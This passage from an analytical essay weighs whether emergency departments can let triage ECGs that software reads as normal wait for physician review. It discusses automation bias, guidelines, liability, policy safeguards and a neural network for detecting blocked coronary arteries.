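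A cheaper first step would be to repeat the seven-year review with a wider search. Researchers could start from every angiogram that showed an acutely blocked artery, including those of patients diagnosed with non-STEMI, and look up how the computer read each patient's first ECG. They could then count all the normal computer readings at triage in the same departments over the same years. Hospitals that store their ECGs centrally may already have most of this information, which would replace the example's borrowed figures with figures from a single group of patients.

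## Is relying on the computer here sound judgement or automation bias?

McLaren introduced his 2019 set of missed heart attacks with the advice never to trust the computer's interpretation of an ECG. A department that defers review trusts that interpretation for as long as the patient waits. This is automation bias if the department accepts the interpretation in place of a check that was warranted. Whether a check is warranted depends on what it would find and the burden it would impose, so the computer's mistakes alone don't show that deferral is automation bias.

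### Complacency, bias and appropriate reliance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine, complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine, and it appears when the automated task competes with other tasks for a person's attention. Automation bias occurs in decisions made with an imperfect aid, when people either overlook a problem that the machine did not flag (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error). A physician who glances at an ECG labeled "normal" and overlooks a bulky T wave may have made an omission error. Both failures affected experts as well as novices. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

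People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

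Lee and See consider reliance appropriate when trust matches what the machine can do. They also want trust to be specific to one function and one situation, and deferring review requires only this narrow kind of trust. For example, a physician might trust 12SL to measure the heart rate and to detect large ST elevation, but not to detect a hyperacute T wave.

They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and the two don't always match. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53 percent of the automation's failures, while the others detected 19 percent. Similarly, a physician who dislikes the software can work under a deferral policy, and one who claims never to trust it may still check carelessly.

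Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling someone complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. They proposed comparing how often a person checks with the best rate. Someone with ten instruments to watch should look less often at one that rarely needs attention, and will sometimes miss a fault there without doing anything wrong. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By that standard, a department that checks computer-normal ECGs later is complacent only if checking them immediately would have been worth the attention taken from other work.

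### Drifting into trust and deciding on it

Suppose a physician has looked at several hundred ECGs that the computer read as normal and found nothing urgent. She spends a little less time on each one, until she reads the label, glances at the tracing and signs. She never decided to rely on the software, doesn't know how often it is wrong, and would probably say that she reads every ECG herself.

Requiring an immediate physician signature on every ECG does not protect the department from automation bias. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people question a machine's accuracy less once they perceive it as reliable at least 70 percent of the time. A normal label correctly rules out a heart attack far more often than that. A physician who interrupts another task to read an ECG is also working under the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

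A department that adopts deferral can decide in advance which computer label lets an electrocardiogram wait, for which patients and at what known error rate. Hughes and colleagues tested the software before suggesting that anyone rely on it. The department's decision could still be wrong, for example because a study was too small, but other people can find the mistake and correct it. They can't do this when a physician gradually stops paying attention, because that leaves no record to inspect.

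### What the decision depends on

Supporters of deferral make their case in words. Reconstructed as an inequality, it is to defer when

*p* × *d* × *h* < *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an ECG the computer reads as normal contains an urgent finding, and *d* is the chance that a physician who looked immediately would see it. *h* is the harm averted by seeing it sooner, and *c* is the average harm from interrupting other work for one immediate check.

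| Term | Best available evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, hidden finding | About 1 in 1,900 for STEMI, and possibly 1 in 380 with other blocked arteries | An estimate that combines several hospitals |
| *d*, physician sees it | 6 of 16 heart attacks | Measured once, in very few patients |
| *h*, harm averted | Catheterization after 80 minutes instead of 238 | A guess, because the two groups also differed in other ways |
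| *c*, harm of a check | Studies of interruptions in general | A guess |

With the STEMI figures, *p* × *d* is about one in 5,100, so deferral is better if 5,100 immediate checks do more harm than one earlier diagnosis prevents. If the true rate is closer to the Canadian figure of one in 350, just 350 checks would have to do that much harm, a condition that is much harder to meet.

Counting only deaths gives a rough idea of what each condition requires. The earlier estimate was that waiting might cause one death per 90,000 normal readings. About 48 percent of checks interrupt another task, and people fail to return to 13 to 18 percent of interrupted tasks, so checking 90,000 ECGs immediately would lead to about 6,700 abandoned tasks. Deferral would save lives overall if more than one in 6,700 of these caused a death. That is conceivable, since a forgotten task could be giving an antibiotic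 to someone with a severe infection, but nobody has measured it. At the Canadian rate, and with the same death rate among delayed patients, the threshold would be about one in 460. That high a rate is much harder to believe, because most forgotten tasks are trivial or somebody else notices them.

The harm from waiting also depends on how long the patient waits. Someone having a heart attack loses little heart muscle in 20 minutes but can lose a great deal in four hours. Patients wait longest when the hospital is busy, which is also when interruptions probably do more harm and the hospital might want to limit deferral of normal ECGs to those times. A fixed limit, such as review within an hour even if the patient is still waiting, would keep *h* from growing when waits are longest.

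Immediate review has two drawbacks that the inequality leaves out. It takes the technician's time, and it can lead to false alarms, in which a physician sees something worrying on a harmless ECG and moves that patient ahead of someone sicker. In the pilot study by Tabner and colleagues, at least one of two physicians wanted a change in care for 19 of 40 patients, so false alarms might not be rare.

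### The case for looking at every ECG

Litell, Meyers and Smith make the opposing case in *Emergency physicians should be shown all triage ECGs* (2019). In the passages that McLaren quotes, they argue that the study by Hughes and colleagues could not support a meaningful conclusion, because it used expert review instead of patient outcomes and included only 855 ECGs. In terms of the inequality, they are saying that *p* was unknown. They were right about that study, because its 222 normal readings could not rule out a significant finding in one of every 40.

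They also want physicians to learn to recognise subtle signs of a heart attack, which would raise *d*. If physicians recognised every such STEMI instead of 37.5 percent, immediate checks would find one in every 1,900 ECGs instead of one in 5,100. This is less than a threefold improvement, so better training alone would not settle whether these ECGs can wait. But the same training would help physicians recognise blocked arteries that never meet the STEMI criteria, which the 1,900 figure excludes. It might also make them less dependent on the label, since PSQH reports that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

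Bracey, Meyers and Smith renewed the objection in their 2022 letter about the study by Winters and colleagues, arguing that emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG. On Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, Stephen Smith asks whether a physician would want to see an ECG that the computer reads as normal or would prefer not to be bothered, and answers, "I'd rather be bothered." ECG reviews are usually short, and three quarters of those in the Los Angeles study took less than 30 seconds.

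Meanwhile, the patient may permanently lose heart muscle. A blood test may not reveal the danger in time. Smith reports, in a comment on a post by McLaren, that the first troponin is negative in a quarter of patients with even a full-blown STEMI.

This is a strong argument if an immediate look would find the heart attack. McLaren's own seven-year review suggests it often would not, since emergency physicians recognised only six of the 16 from the first ECG. Even experts disagree about some of these tracings. Ken Grauer, commenting on McLaren's 2019 cases, thought the first patient's ECG was suspicious but not diagnostic, because a thickened heart muscle could explain its shape. He thought the other six should suggest a heart attack to an experienced reader, but not everyone who works at a triage desk has that experience.

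A short look can also do more harm than its length suggests. If the physician was about to order a drug and forgets, another patient is harmed, even if the ECG took only 20 seconds to read. The letters' argument would have to account for that harm too. On Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, Grauer asked what a fair "true cost" would be in the Detroit cost study and what value to put on detecting a STEMI. His question applies equally to the claim that every ECG deserves an immediate look.

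Clay Smith, a different Smith, would rather start by reducing pop-ups and other distractions in the electronic health record. This is sensible, but a hospital can do both. Removing pop-ups weakens the case for deferral only if each interruption does more harm when there are many of them, because interrupting a physician to check an ECG would then do less harm in a calmer department.

DiFabio and Patel, who reviewed the Massachusetts study for JournalFeed, take a middle position. They call its results promising and can imagine software eventually relieving physicians of this work. But they do not expect to change their own practice for now, partly because the study did not look for other dangers an ECG can reveal, such as abnormal levels of salts in the blood.

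### The later reader sees the same label

Deferral relies on a later physician to find what the computer missed. That physician will usually see "normal" printed above the tracing. The patient will also have been waiting for some time without anyone treating the ECG as urgent. Both facts could make the physician less careful.

The computer's label can influence treatment without changing how someone describes the tracing. In one small experiment, medical residents saw an ECG from a woman with inflammation around the heart but healthy coronary arteries. Some copies carried a printed heart attack warning. Residents who saw the warning were more likely to send her for catheterization, although their own interpretations of the ECG did not reflect the warning. Acting on a false warning is a commission error, and a false "normal" may not have as strong an effect.

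*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence about findings that the software omits. It compares 159,630 readings by GE's 12SL software at a Los Angeles hospital with the reports that physicians finalised. Physicians deleted terms related to ischemia, including old heart attacks, from 7,290 reports but added them only 869 times. The software may overdiagnose more often than it misses, but people may also find it easier to correct a wrong statement than to notice a missing one. The study has no patient outcomes that could distinguish the two explanations.

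The immediate reader usually sees the label too, so this is only partly an objection to deferral. The later reader has an advantage, because the patient is there to describe the pain. But deferral removes one of two chances to notice the problem. Grauer advises interpreting the ECG before looking at the computer's reading. Instructing physicians to do this may not be enough, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about instructions. Folding the header under, or hiding the interpretation on the screen until the physician has entered a reading, would make the advice harder to ignore.

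The harm would be greater if nobody read the ECG later, as the protocol that Stanley and colleagues tested would allow. The inequality does not justify that policy, because *h* is the harm of a delayed diagnosis, not a missed one.

### Would physicians lose practice?

Deferral removes only the extra look at triage, because the treating physician still reads every patient's ECG. Physicians who see fewer ECGs might become worse at reading them, but these extra looks offer little practice in recognising the dangerous cases. If one in 1,900 normal readings hides a STEMI, a department that defers 17 ECGs a day would defer a hidden STEMI about every four months. If 30 physicians shared the work, each would encounter one about every nine years.

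Physicians can't learn to recognise a pattern from examples that far apart, especially if nobody tells them afterwards which patients had a blocked artery. Collections of cases such as McLaren's are much better for learning it. A department that defers review could have its physicians practise on such cases regularly, and add any that its own software misses. This would follow the part of Litell, Meyers and Smith's advice that doesn't depend on interrupting anyone.

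### Software and patients change

A measured error rate applies to a particular program and group of patients, so Lee and See would want trust to change when either one does. If a hospital switches to another manufacturer's machine, the Massachusetts figures no longer support its policy.

How often physicians correct the software's readings can be a misleading guide to its performance. Chiu and colleagues found that physicians edited 42 percent of the readings in 2011–12 and only 18 percent in 2023. Improvements to the software may explain some of this, as the researchers suggest. But much of the fall came while version 22 of the software, 12SL, was producing most of the readings. It produced 88 percent of them in 2015–16, when physicians edited 48 percent, and 65 percent in 2019–20, when physicians edited 22 percent. Even if physicians had edited none of the readings from the newer version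 23 in 2019–20, they would have edited only about 25 percent of the rest.

Something besides the software must therefore have changed. Different physicians may have read the electrocardiograms, which could matter because those with less than 15 years of experience edited 25 percent of reports, while those with 16 to 23 years edited 42 percent. The patients may also have been different, or physicians may have begun to accept more of what the computer printed. A hospital that took the falling number of corrections as proof of better software could be overlooking growing complacency among its physicians.

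### Who takes the risk and who answers for it

Deferral spares physicians interruptions and technicians some walking, and it may protect the patients those physicians are already treating. The harm falls on the patient in the waiting room with an unrecognised heart attack. The physicians who decide on the policy benefit from it, which gives them a reason to overestimate the harm of interruptions.

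Most patients both bear the risk of deferral and benefit from it during one visit. Someone waits with a normal ECG, and an hour later is being treated by a physician who would otherwise be interrupted to review another patient's. If the inequality holds, an average patient who did not yet know the diagnosis would do better under deferral. This isn't true of a patient over 80 with chest pain, who has roughly three times the average risk after a normal reading but benefits no more than anyone else from an uninterrupted physician. Keeping immediate review for such patients is therefore fairer as well as more efficient.

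A deliberate policy also changes who should answer for a missed heart attack. A technician who files an ECG as the rules require has not been complacent, even if the patient turns out to have a blocked artery, so Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming the operator applies. The people who approved the policy should answer for the error rate they accepted. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" for automation that managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. A hospital that saves physicians' time through deferral, then blames the triage nurse when the software misses a heart attack, would fit that description.

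### How a sound policy could become bias

The policy could go wrong without anyone deciding to change it. A department might start by deferring "normal" ECGs in young patients with palpitations, then add "otherwise normal" ones, then patients with chest pain, without measuring the error rate again. Nurses might also begin to treat the label as a judgement about the patient, a use nobody has tested the software for, so that a man who is sweating and in severe pain waits because his ECG was normal.

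Regular audits can catch some of this drift if they start from every patient who turned out to have a blocked artery. Starting from physicians' corrections would miss any heart attack that both the computer and the physician overlooked.

Even a good audit in one hospital would detect only large changes. With 17 deferred ECGs a day and one hidden STEMI in every 1,900, a department would expect about three misses a year. If it investigated whenever it counted seven or more in a year, it would investigate needlessly about one year in 22. It would detect a tripling of the error rate within a year about 84 percent of the time, but a rise of half only about 21 percent of the time. Hospitals that use the same software and the same deferral rule could detect smaller changes by pooling their counts.

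## What do guidelines, manufacturers and hospital policies say?

Articles about deferral often describe the ten-minute recommendation as a deadline for physicians. In their abstract, Deutsch and colleagues write that the American Heart Association recommends physician interpretation within ten minutes. In their introduction, they write only that a clinician should screen the ECG, which is closer to the guidelines' wording. The difference affects what a hospital can do, because nurses and paramedics are clinicians too.

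### The ten-minute recommendation

The 2021 American guideline on chest pain says that everyone with acute chest pain should have an ECG "acquired and reviewed for STEMI within 10 minutes of arrival", as reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*. The recommendation doesn't specify who should review the ECG.

In the current American guideline on acute coronary syndromes, Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) recommend that staff record and interpret an ECG within ten minutes for anyone suspected of having one. In their explanation, they describe the reader as "a trained clinician". For patients in an ambulance, they accept a paramedic's reading, since trained paramedics can identify a STEMI with high accuracy. The American College of Emergency Physicians helped develop the guideline and endorsed it.

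The European Society of Cardiology guideline (ESC, 2023) is the society's first to cover every kind of acute coronary syndrome. It sets a ten-minute target for the electrocardiogram, counted from the patient's first contact with medical staff.

Neither American recommendation mentions computer readings. Under the loose wording of the 2021 recommendation, a hospital could argue that the software has already reviewed the ECG for STEMI, but the 2025 explanation calls for a trained clinician. Deferring the ECG of a patient with a suspected heart attack therefore departs from the current American guideline, unless a trained clinician other than a physician reads it in time.

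That person could be a triage nurse. A hospital that trained its nurses to check computer-normal ECGs for ST elevation could probably satisfy both guidelines without interrupting physicians. But the nurses would see the same printed "normal" and be prone to the same automation bias. In McLaren's seven-year review, physicians recognised only six of the 16 heart attacks from the first ECG, and there is no obvious reason nurses would do better.

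The conflict also applies only to certain patients. The 2025 guideline covers people without chest pain only if staff suspect an acute coronary syndrome. A 25-year-old with palpitations may get an ECG under a broad nursing protocol even though nobody suspects a heart attack, and neither American recommendation clearly sets a deadline for reading that ECG. In the Massachusetts department, 42 percent of the patients with normal or otherwise normal readings had their ECG for something other than chest pain. If the department defers about 17 ECGs a day, about 7 would fall outside the chest pain recommendation, though staff would suspect a heart attack in some of those patients.

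The ten-minute reading is meant mainly to find STEMI. Rao and colleagues use a threshold of 1 millimetre of ST elevation, except in V2 and V3, where it ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 millimetres depending on sex and age. Software can measure ST elevation directly, so deferring physician review conflicts more with the recommendation's wording than with its purpose. But Rao and colleagues also want clinicians to suspect a posterior heart attack when the ST segment dips in V1 to V3, and software can miss a slight dip.

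Both recommendations have the strongest rating, but the evidence for them is weaker than the rating suggests. The 2021 guideline classes it as limited data, and the 2025 guideline relies on nonrandomised studies. The American College of Cardiology (ACC 2025) describes the 2025 guideline as focusing mainly on heart attacks that begin in a diseased coronary artery, but interruptions mostly affect people other than those patients. The guideline also states that guidelines suit most circumstances but not all, and should not replace clinical judgement, so a hospital can depart from the ten-minute goal if it has good reasons.

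### What manufacturers require

GE Healthcare warns in the guide to its 12SL ECG software that a qualified physician must review every analysis, and that physicians should use the software only to supplement the patient's history, symptoms and other tests. Philips gives similar advice about its own program, adding that no automated analysis is completely reliable. Neither warning sets a time limit for the review, so a hospital can let ECGs that the software reads as normal wait without contradicting either one, provided a physician eventually reads every one.

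According to the intended use that GE registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, its software provides an initial interpretation, which a physician may then confirm, edit or delete. Joint recommendations on ECG standards from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology Foundation and the Heart Rhythm Society also call for a physician to over-read every computer report. A computer reading of "normal" is therefore preliminary until a physician reviews it.

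GE's other statements are less cautious. The same guide lists the study by Hughes and colleagues among the software's benefits, and quotes their conclusion that eliminating physician review of normal triage ECGs may be safe. On its product page, GE Healthcare advertises 12SL as an "automated second opinion" that minimises the time physicians spend over-reading. That description fits a cardiologist's office better than triage, where the computer reads the ECG before a physician does.

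The guide also cites an early evaluation in which physicians changed 63 of the computer's 8,632 normal readings (0.7 percent) to abnormal. The physicians were editing the computer's reports, so they knew its readings, and the patients were not specifically triage patients.

The quotation from Hughes and colleagues appears in a part of the guide that GE presents as a disclosure of everything published about 12SL, favourable or not. The warning is an instruction to users, so a hospital shouldn't take the quotation as GE's permission to skip the reading.

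### Rules that hospitals have adopted

Deferring physician review is still mostly a proposal. Deutsch and colleagues don't suggest a maximum wait, and they say their study is not meant to encourage physicians to skip reading the ECG when they evaluate the patient.

No department appears to have published its patients' outcomes after it began delaying, but not eliminating, physician review of triage electrocardiograms that the computer reads as normal. Hospitals have, however, adopted other rules that depend on the computer's reading.

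| Source | Status | What the computer's reading decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Proposal | "Normal" ECGs do not interrupt a physician |
| Deutsch and colleagues | Proposal | "Normal" and "otherwise normal" ECGs wait for the patient's evaluation |
| Stanley and colleagues | Adopted | ECGs that the machine reads as normal need no clinician's review |
| Hospital in GE Healthcare's guide | Adopted, replaced in 2006 | Only a STEMI reading leads to immediate physician review |
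| Min, Ryu and colleagues (2014) | Adopted | A STEMI reading summons the catheterization team |

The hospital in GE's guide is the one that later switched to physician review of every ECG within ten minutes. Its earlier rule let far more ECGs wait than a rule deferring only those the computer reads as normal. Of 340 consecutive patients with ECG changes that called for emergency treatment, the software failed to identify 92, or 27 percent. More than half of those 92 ECGs carried the words "myocardial infarction, age undetermined", which staff can easily misread as meaning an old heart attack.

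The comparable figure for normal and otherwise normal readings was 4.1 percent in the seven-year review. The two studies selected their patients differently, but the gap is wide enough to affect how a hospital should write its policy. The policy should list the labels that allow an ECG to wait and send everything else to a physician. If it lists only the labels that justify an interruption, an ambiguous reading will wait by default.

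Min and colleagues studied a hospital that used the software to speed up treatment. Previously, an emergency physician decided when to call the catheterization team. Under the new rule, a single page went out whenever the software read the ECG as a STEMI. GE's guide also cites an ambulance service where the software could summon the team without a physician. Researchers there found the rate of unnecessary calls acceptable.

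Success with such rules is weak evidence for deferral. A false STEMI reading brings a team of specialists who soon discover the mistake, but a false normal reading leaves the patient waiting.

### Would a department be liable?

*Missed STEMI Time Frames Will Complicate ED Malpractice Defense*, an article for emergency departments, presents the views of Kendall McKenzie, chair of emergency medicine at the University of Mississippi Medical Center. He considers the time from arrival to the first ECG the main legal issue. He thinks departments should record ECGs for a broad range of patients and review them immediately. In his opinion, a department can't defend having no ECG for a patient who turns out to have a STEMI. But he says guidelines do not necessarily set the standard of care, the legal measure of what a competent physician would have done.

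This is one physician's opinion and does not settle how a court would treat an ECG that staff recorded promptly and then deliberately left unread. The patient's lawyer could cite the ten-minute recommendation and call an expert who sees a heart attack on the tracing. The hospital could cite the studies of computer-normal readings and argue that immediate physician review often would not have helped.

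A written policy might help the hospital by showing that it considered the risk and chose which patients could wait, but it could hurt the hospital if staff ignored it. A department that promises to read every ECG within an hour and leaves one for four hours has broken its own rule, so it should set a time limit it can meet on a busy night.

### What a cautious policy would include

No published protocol for deferral has been tested on patients, so the following rules are a reconstruction from the failures described in the literature.

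| Item | Possible rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Only "normal ECG" may wait | Minor findings hide behind a reassuring label |
| Software | The policy names the program, version and settings | An update changes what "normal" means |
| Patients | High-risk and visibly ill patients get immediate review | The same label carries more risk in some patients |
| QT interval | A long printed value leads to immediate review | The software measures a problem but omits the warning |
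| Earlier ECG | A new change leads to immediate review | A faint change looks harmless on its own |
| Repeat ECG | Staff record another within 30 minutes if pain persists | The artery closes, or the signs appear, after the first ECG |
| Maximum wait | A physician reads the ECG within an hour | A delay of minutes becomes a delay of hours |
| Final reading | A named physician reads every ECG | The patient leaves before anyone has looked |
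| Audit | Staff trace blocked arteries back to the first ECG | Nobody notices what the computer missed |

#### Label and software

If only "normal" ECGs wait, the department may lose about half of the reduction in interruptions it would get from deferring "otherwise normal" ones too. Of the 2,275 ECGs that Deutsch and colleagues studied, 1,105 were labeled "otherwise normal", although the earlier count by Villarroel and colleagues implies a loss of only a quarter. Either loss would matter, but nearly all the evidence on "otherwise normal" ECGs comes from one hospital. The department could start deferring them after measuring its own error rate.

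The policy should name the software version because GE's guide applies only to version 23 of 12SL. GE added detection of the Brugada pattern, a sign of an electrical disorder, in 2015, so an older machine may not flag it. The screening mode that suppresses low-confidence statements should stay off. The alerts for STEMI and dangerous rhythms work only if the hospital has enabled them, and a separate alert for other acute coronary syndromes requires an optional program that GE does not offer on every machine. A hospital with several models should check each one.

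#### Which patients should not wait

The most cautious choice would be to defer physician review only for adults with no chest pain and no suspected heart attack. This would follow both American recommendations but lose more than half of the benefit. A hospital willing to depart from them could keep immediate review for everyone over 80 and for people 60 or older with chest pain.

Anyone who has fainted should also get immediate review, because a blood test won't reveal a dangerous rhythm disorder. So should patients who are sweating, are in severe pain or otherwise look very ill. The policy should state that nurses can ask for a physician whatever the computer's reading, since a written rule about those readings might otherwise discourage them.

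#### The QT interval

The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS spike to the end of the T wave. 12SL always prints its length, corrected for heart rate, but doesn't always flag it when it is too long. GE cites a study of 97,046 ECGs in which the printed value was prolonged on 16,235. The software added "Prolonged QT" to only 7,709 of these, or 47 percent.

Some of the other 8,526 would have had another abnormality that sent them to a physician anyway. A technician who can't read an ECG can easily catch the rest by comparing the printed number with a limit. The limit in that study was 470 milliseconds for women over 60 and 460 for everyone else.

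#### Earlier ECGs

Rao and colleagues recommend comparing a nondiagnostic ECG with earlier ones. Technicians can't be expected to judge subtle differences, but once the tracing reaches the central system, GE's comparison program can flag some of them, such as larger T waves in a group of leads. A department could require this comparison to find no significant change before it lets an ECG wait. The program can't compare earlier tracings that are on paper or in an offline archive, so it prints a request for a manual comparison. Many young patients won't have an earlier ECG.

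The most useful earlier tracing may be only an hour old. In a case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, physicians noticed subtle hyperacute T waves and looked for the ambulance ECG. According to the blog, without these steps the usual tests would have ruled out a heart attack, and the patient might have gone home. An artery can reopen on the way to the hospital and leave a nearly normal ECG at triage. If the ambulance ECG was abnormal, a physician should therefore see both tracings immediately, even if the computer reads the triage one as normal.

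#### Repeat ECGs and blood tests

In a large American registry that Rao and colleagues cite, 11 percent of patients with a STEMI had a nondiagnostic first ECG. Of these, 72.4 percent (8 percent of all STEMI patients) had a diagnostic ECG within 90 minutes. A physician who read the first ECG immediately could not have found a STEMI on it, though an expert might have seen something suspicious. A second ECG therefore matters more for these patients than a quick reading of the first.

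GE's guide cites ambulance data that suggest when to repeat the ECG. Of 325 STEMIs, paramedics found 275 on the first ECG, 30 on the second and 20 on the third. Nine tenths of the STEMIs found on later ECGs appeared within 25 minutes of the first ECG. Repeating the ECG after 25 to 30 minutes would probably catch most changes that develop early, if waiting-room patients resemble ambulance patients. People who have had pain for longer may differ.

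If half of the patients with chest pain still had it after 30 minutes, a department that deferred 17 ECGs a day would record about five extra ECGs a day. Only those with a new abnormality would interrupt a physician, but recording the repeats would take some of the technicians' time that deferral saves.

Staff should also draw blood for troponin at triage without waiting for a physician's order. Rao and colleagues recommend repeating a nondiagnostic high-sensitivity test after one to two hours. They accept a single test only if staff draw the blood at least three hours after symptoms began. A normal first result in someone whose pain started an hour ago therefore doesn't justify delaying physician review of the ECG any further.

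#### The maximum wait

Rao and colleagues report that each 30-minute delay in treating a STEMI is associated with a 7.5 percent relative increase in the risk of dying within a year. Assuming each half hour adds the same amount, a patient whose risk is 10 percent with prompt treatment would have a risk of about 11.5 percent after an extra hour and 16 percent after an extra four hours. The data are observational, and patients whose treatment is delayed may be sicker to begin with, but the association still suggests that preventing the longest waits matters most.

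In departments where patients usually wait two or three hours, a one-hour limit would postpone the extra check for nearly every normal ECG rather than remove it, because the limit would pass before a physician saw the patient. Physicians could then read several ECGs at once, but 17 a day is fewer than one an hour, so there would often be only one to read. The remaining benefit is that a physician could finish a task such as entering a drug order before looking at the ECG, which may be most of what deferral can safely offer a crowded department.

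#### Final reading and audit

The policy should name the physician responsible for each waiting ECG and require the time of reading to be recorded. Some patients leave before a physician has seen them, and if review is deferred, their ECGs might go unread until a cardiologist gets to them. A physician should read these ECGs the same day and be able to call the patient back. For patients who stay, the physician should read the ECG with the computer's interpretation hidden.

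The department could first run a three-month trial in which physicians still see every ECG immediately but staff record which ones would have waited. At 17 a day, that would produce about 1,550 ECGs, among which we would expect roughly one hidden STEMI. This is far too few to show that the policy is safe, but the trial could reveal that a machine has the wrong settings or that nobody at a nurse's desk checks for ambulance ECGs. Once ECGs begin to wait, the audit should start with every patient found to have an acutely blocked artery, including those recorded as non-STEMI, and trace back to their triage ECGs. The policy should also set in advance how many misses would suspend it, so that the decision doesn't fall to physicians who have become used to fewer interruptions.

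## Could newer AI software do the sorting more safely?

Many safeguards in such a policy exist because rule-based software misses some blocked arteries. A hospital could also run a second program on the ECGs that the first reads as normal, and let an ECG wait only if both read it as normal. Critics of deferral have tested one candidate, a neural network called Queen of Hearts, which Powerful Medical offers in its PMcardio app.

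### Learning from angiograms instead of rules

A neural network is a long series of calculations containing many adjustable numbers. Its developers give it ECGs with the correct answers, rather than writing rules about the ST segment. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the network's output matches those answers as closely as possible. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) describes training Queen of Hearts on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome. The network has about 210,000 adjustable numbers. It extracts features from each lead, combines them into a score between 0 and 1, and reports an OMI if the score is above a threshold.

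This kind of training could help with deferral because a network can learn patterns that experts recognise but have not defined in numbers, such as a hyperacute T wave. Many of the correct answers used in training came from angiograms, so the network learned to detect blocked arteries and not just to reproduce a cardiologist's reading. The rest came from two experts, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, who have argued against deferral.

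The drawback is that people can look up 12SL's rules but not the network's. The program can highlight the parts of a tracing that most affected its score, but a hospital has to test it to learn how often it is wrong.

The version that researchers tested on ECGs the computer had read as normal reported only whether an OMI was present. A negative result therefore did not mean the ECG was normal, because the software would not have flagged high potassium or the Brugada pattern. That version could supplement the older software but not replace it.

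### Forty-two heart attacks with a normal reading

*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* tests the network on patients with a proven OMI and at least one ECG that rule-based software had read as "normal" or "otherwise normal". The researchers began with 65 cases, most of them from Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. They excluded six that did not meet their definition and 17 whose ECGs were in the network's training data, which left 42. In 26 of these patients, the angiogram showed no blood flow past the blockage.

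| Older software's reading of the first ECG | Patients | Network: OMI | Network: unsure | Network: not OMI, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or otherwise normal | 37 | 29 | 2 | 6 |
| Anything else | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 34 | 2 | 6 |

The network identified an OMI on 34 of the 42 first ECGs, or 81 percent. A physician would have seen five of those 34 immediately anyway, because the older software had labeled them abnormal. Of the 37 ECGs that could have been deferred, the network identified 29, or 78 percent. This rises to 84 percent if physicians also review the ECGs about which the network was unsure. Even with both programs and that extra review, the other six patients, or 16 percent of the 37 (confidence interval 6 to 32 percent), would have waited.

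In 30 of the 42 cases, the network identified an OMI on at least one ECG, while the older software did not report a heart attack on any of the patient's ECGs. Repeating the ECG and relying on the older software would therefore not have been enough for these patients. In eight other cases, both programs reported a heart attack, but the network did so a mean of 69 minutes sooner. That mean includes two patients for whom both programs reported the heart attack on the same ECG. In the cases where the network was faster and the times are known, it was ahead by 40 to 150 minutes.

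These results probably overstate how well the network would do at triage. The sample includes only OMIs that Smith recognised on an ECG, and he had also labelled ECGs for the network's training. The study therefore partly measures how well the network learned to match Smith's readings, and the network may well miss more of the blocked arteries that he can't detect. A teaching blog also favours instructive cases over typical ones. One of the study's authors works for Powerful Medical.

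The sample also has no patients without an OMI. A program that printed "OMI" on every ECG would have scored 100 percent.

### How many false alarms would there be?

In the earlier example of 10,000 triage ECGs, the older software labeled 4,490 normal or otherwise normal. Of these, 2.3 belonged to patients with a STEMI, or as many as 11.9 to patients with any acutely blocked artery. To estimate the false alarms among the rest, we need the network's specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly identifies as not having it.

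Herman and colleagues report that the network had a specificity of 97.5 percent when they set its threshold to match the STEMI criteria, and 93.7 percent at the lower threshold they considered optimal. The case series gives the network's specificity as 97.7 percent, which would mean about 100 false alarms, but Herman and colleagues report that figure for the STEMI criteria. The case series does not state the threshold used.

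The network's sensitivity figures also need adjusting, because 159 of the 489 OMIs met the STEMI criteria, and the older software would rarely label such ECGs normal. At the lower threshold, the network detected 394 of the 489. If those included all 159, it detected 235 of the other 330, or 71 percent. At the higher threshold, the same calculation gives 163 of 330, or 49 percent.

| Network's threshold | False alarms | Found, if 2.3 are hidden | Found, if 11.9 are hidden | False alarms per heart attack found |
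|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 280 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 33 to 170 |
| Higher | 115 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 19 to 100 |

Even at these ratios, false alarms do little harm if they only make a physician look at ECGs that would otherwise have waited. A department that defers 17 ECGs a day would have about one such interruption a day at the lower threshold and three a week at the higher one. It would still avoid at least 94 percent of the interruptions that deferring all 17 would prevent.

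The physician's response to a flagged ECG matters more. Most of the flagged ECGs will look normal, and the physician has no easy way to tell which ones are false alarms. If one in 20 of the false alarms at the lower threshold led to an emergency angiogram, 14 patients would have an unnecessary procedure for every 1.6 STEMIs found. If physicians got used to dismissing the alarms, they would dismiss real ones too. A reasonable response might be to repeat the ECG within minutes and see the patient sooner.

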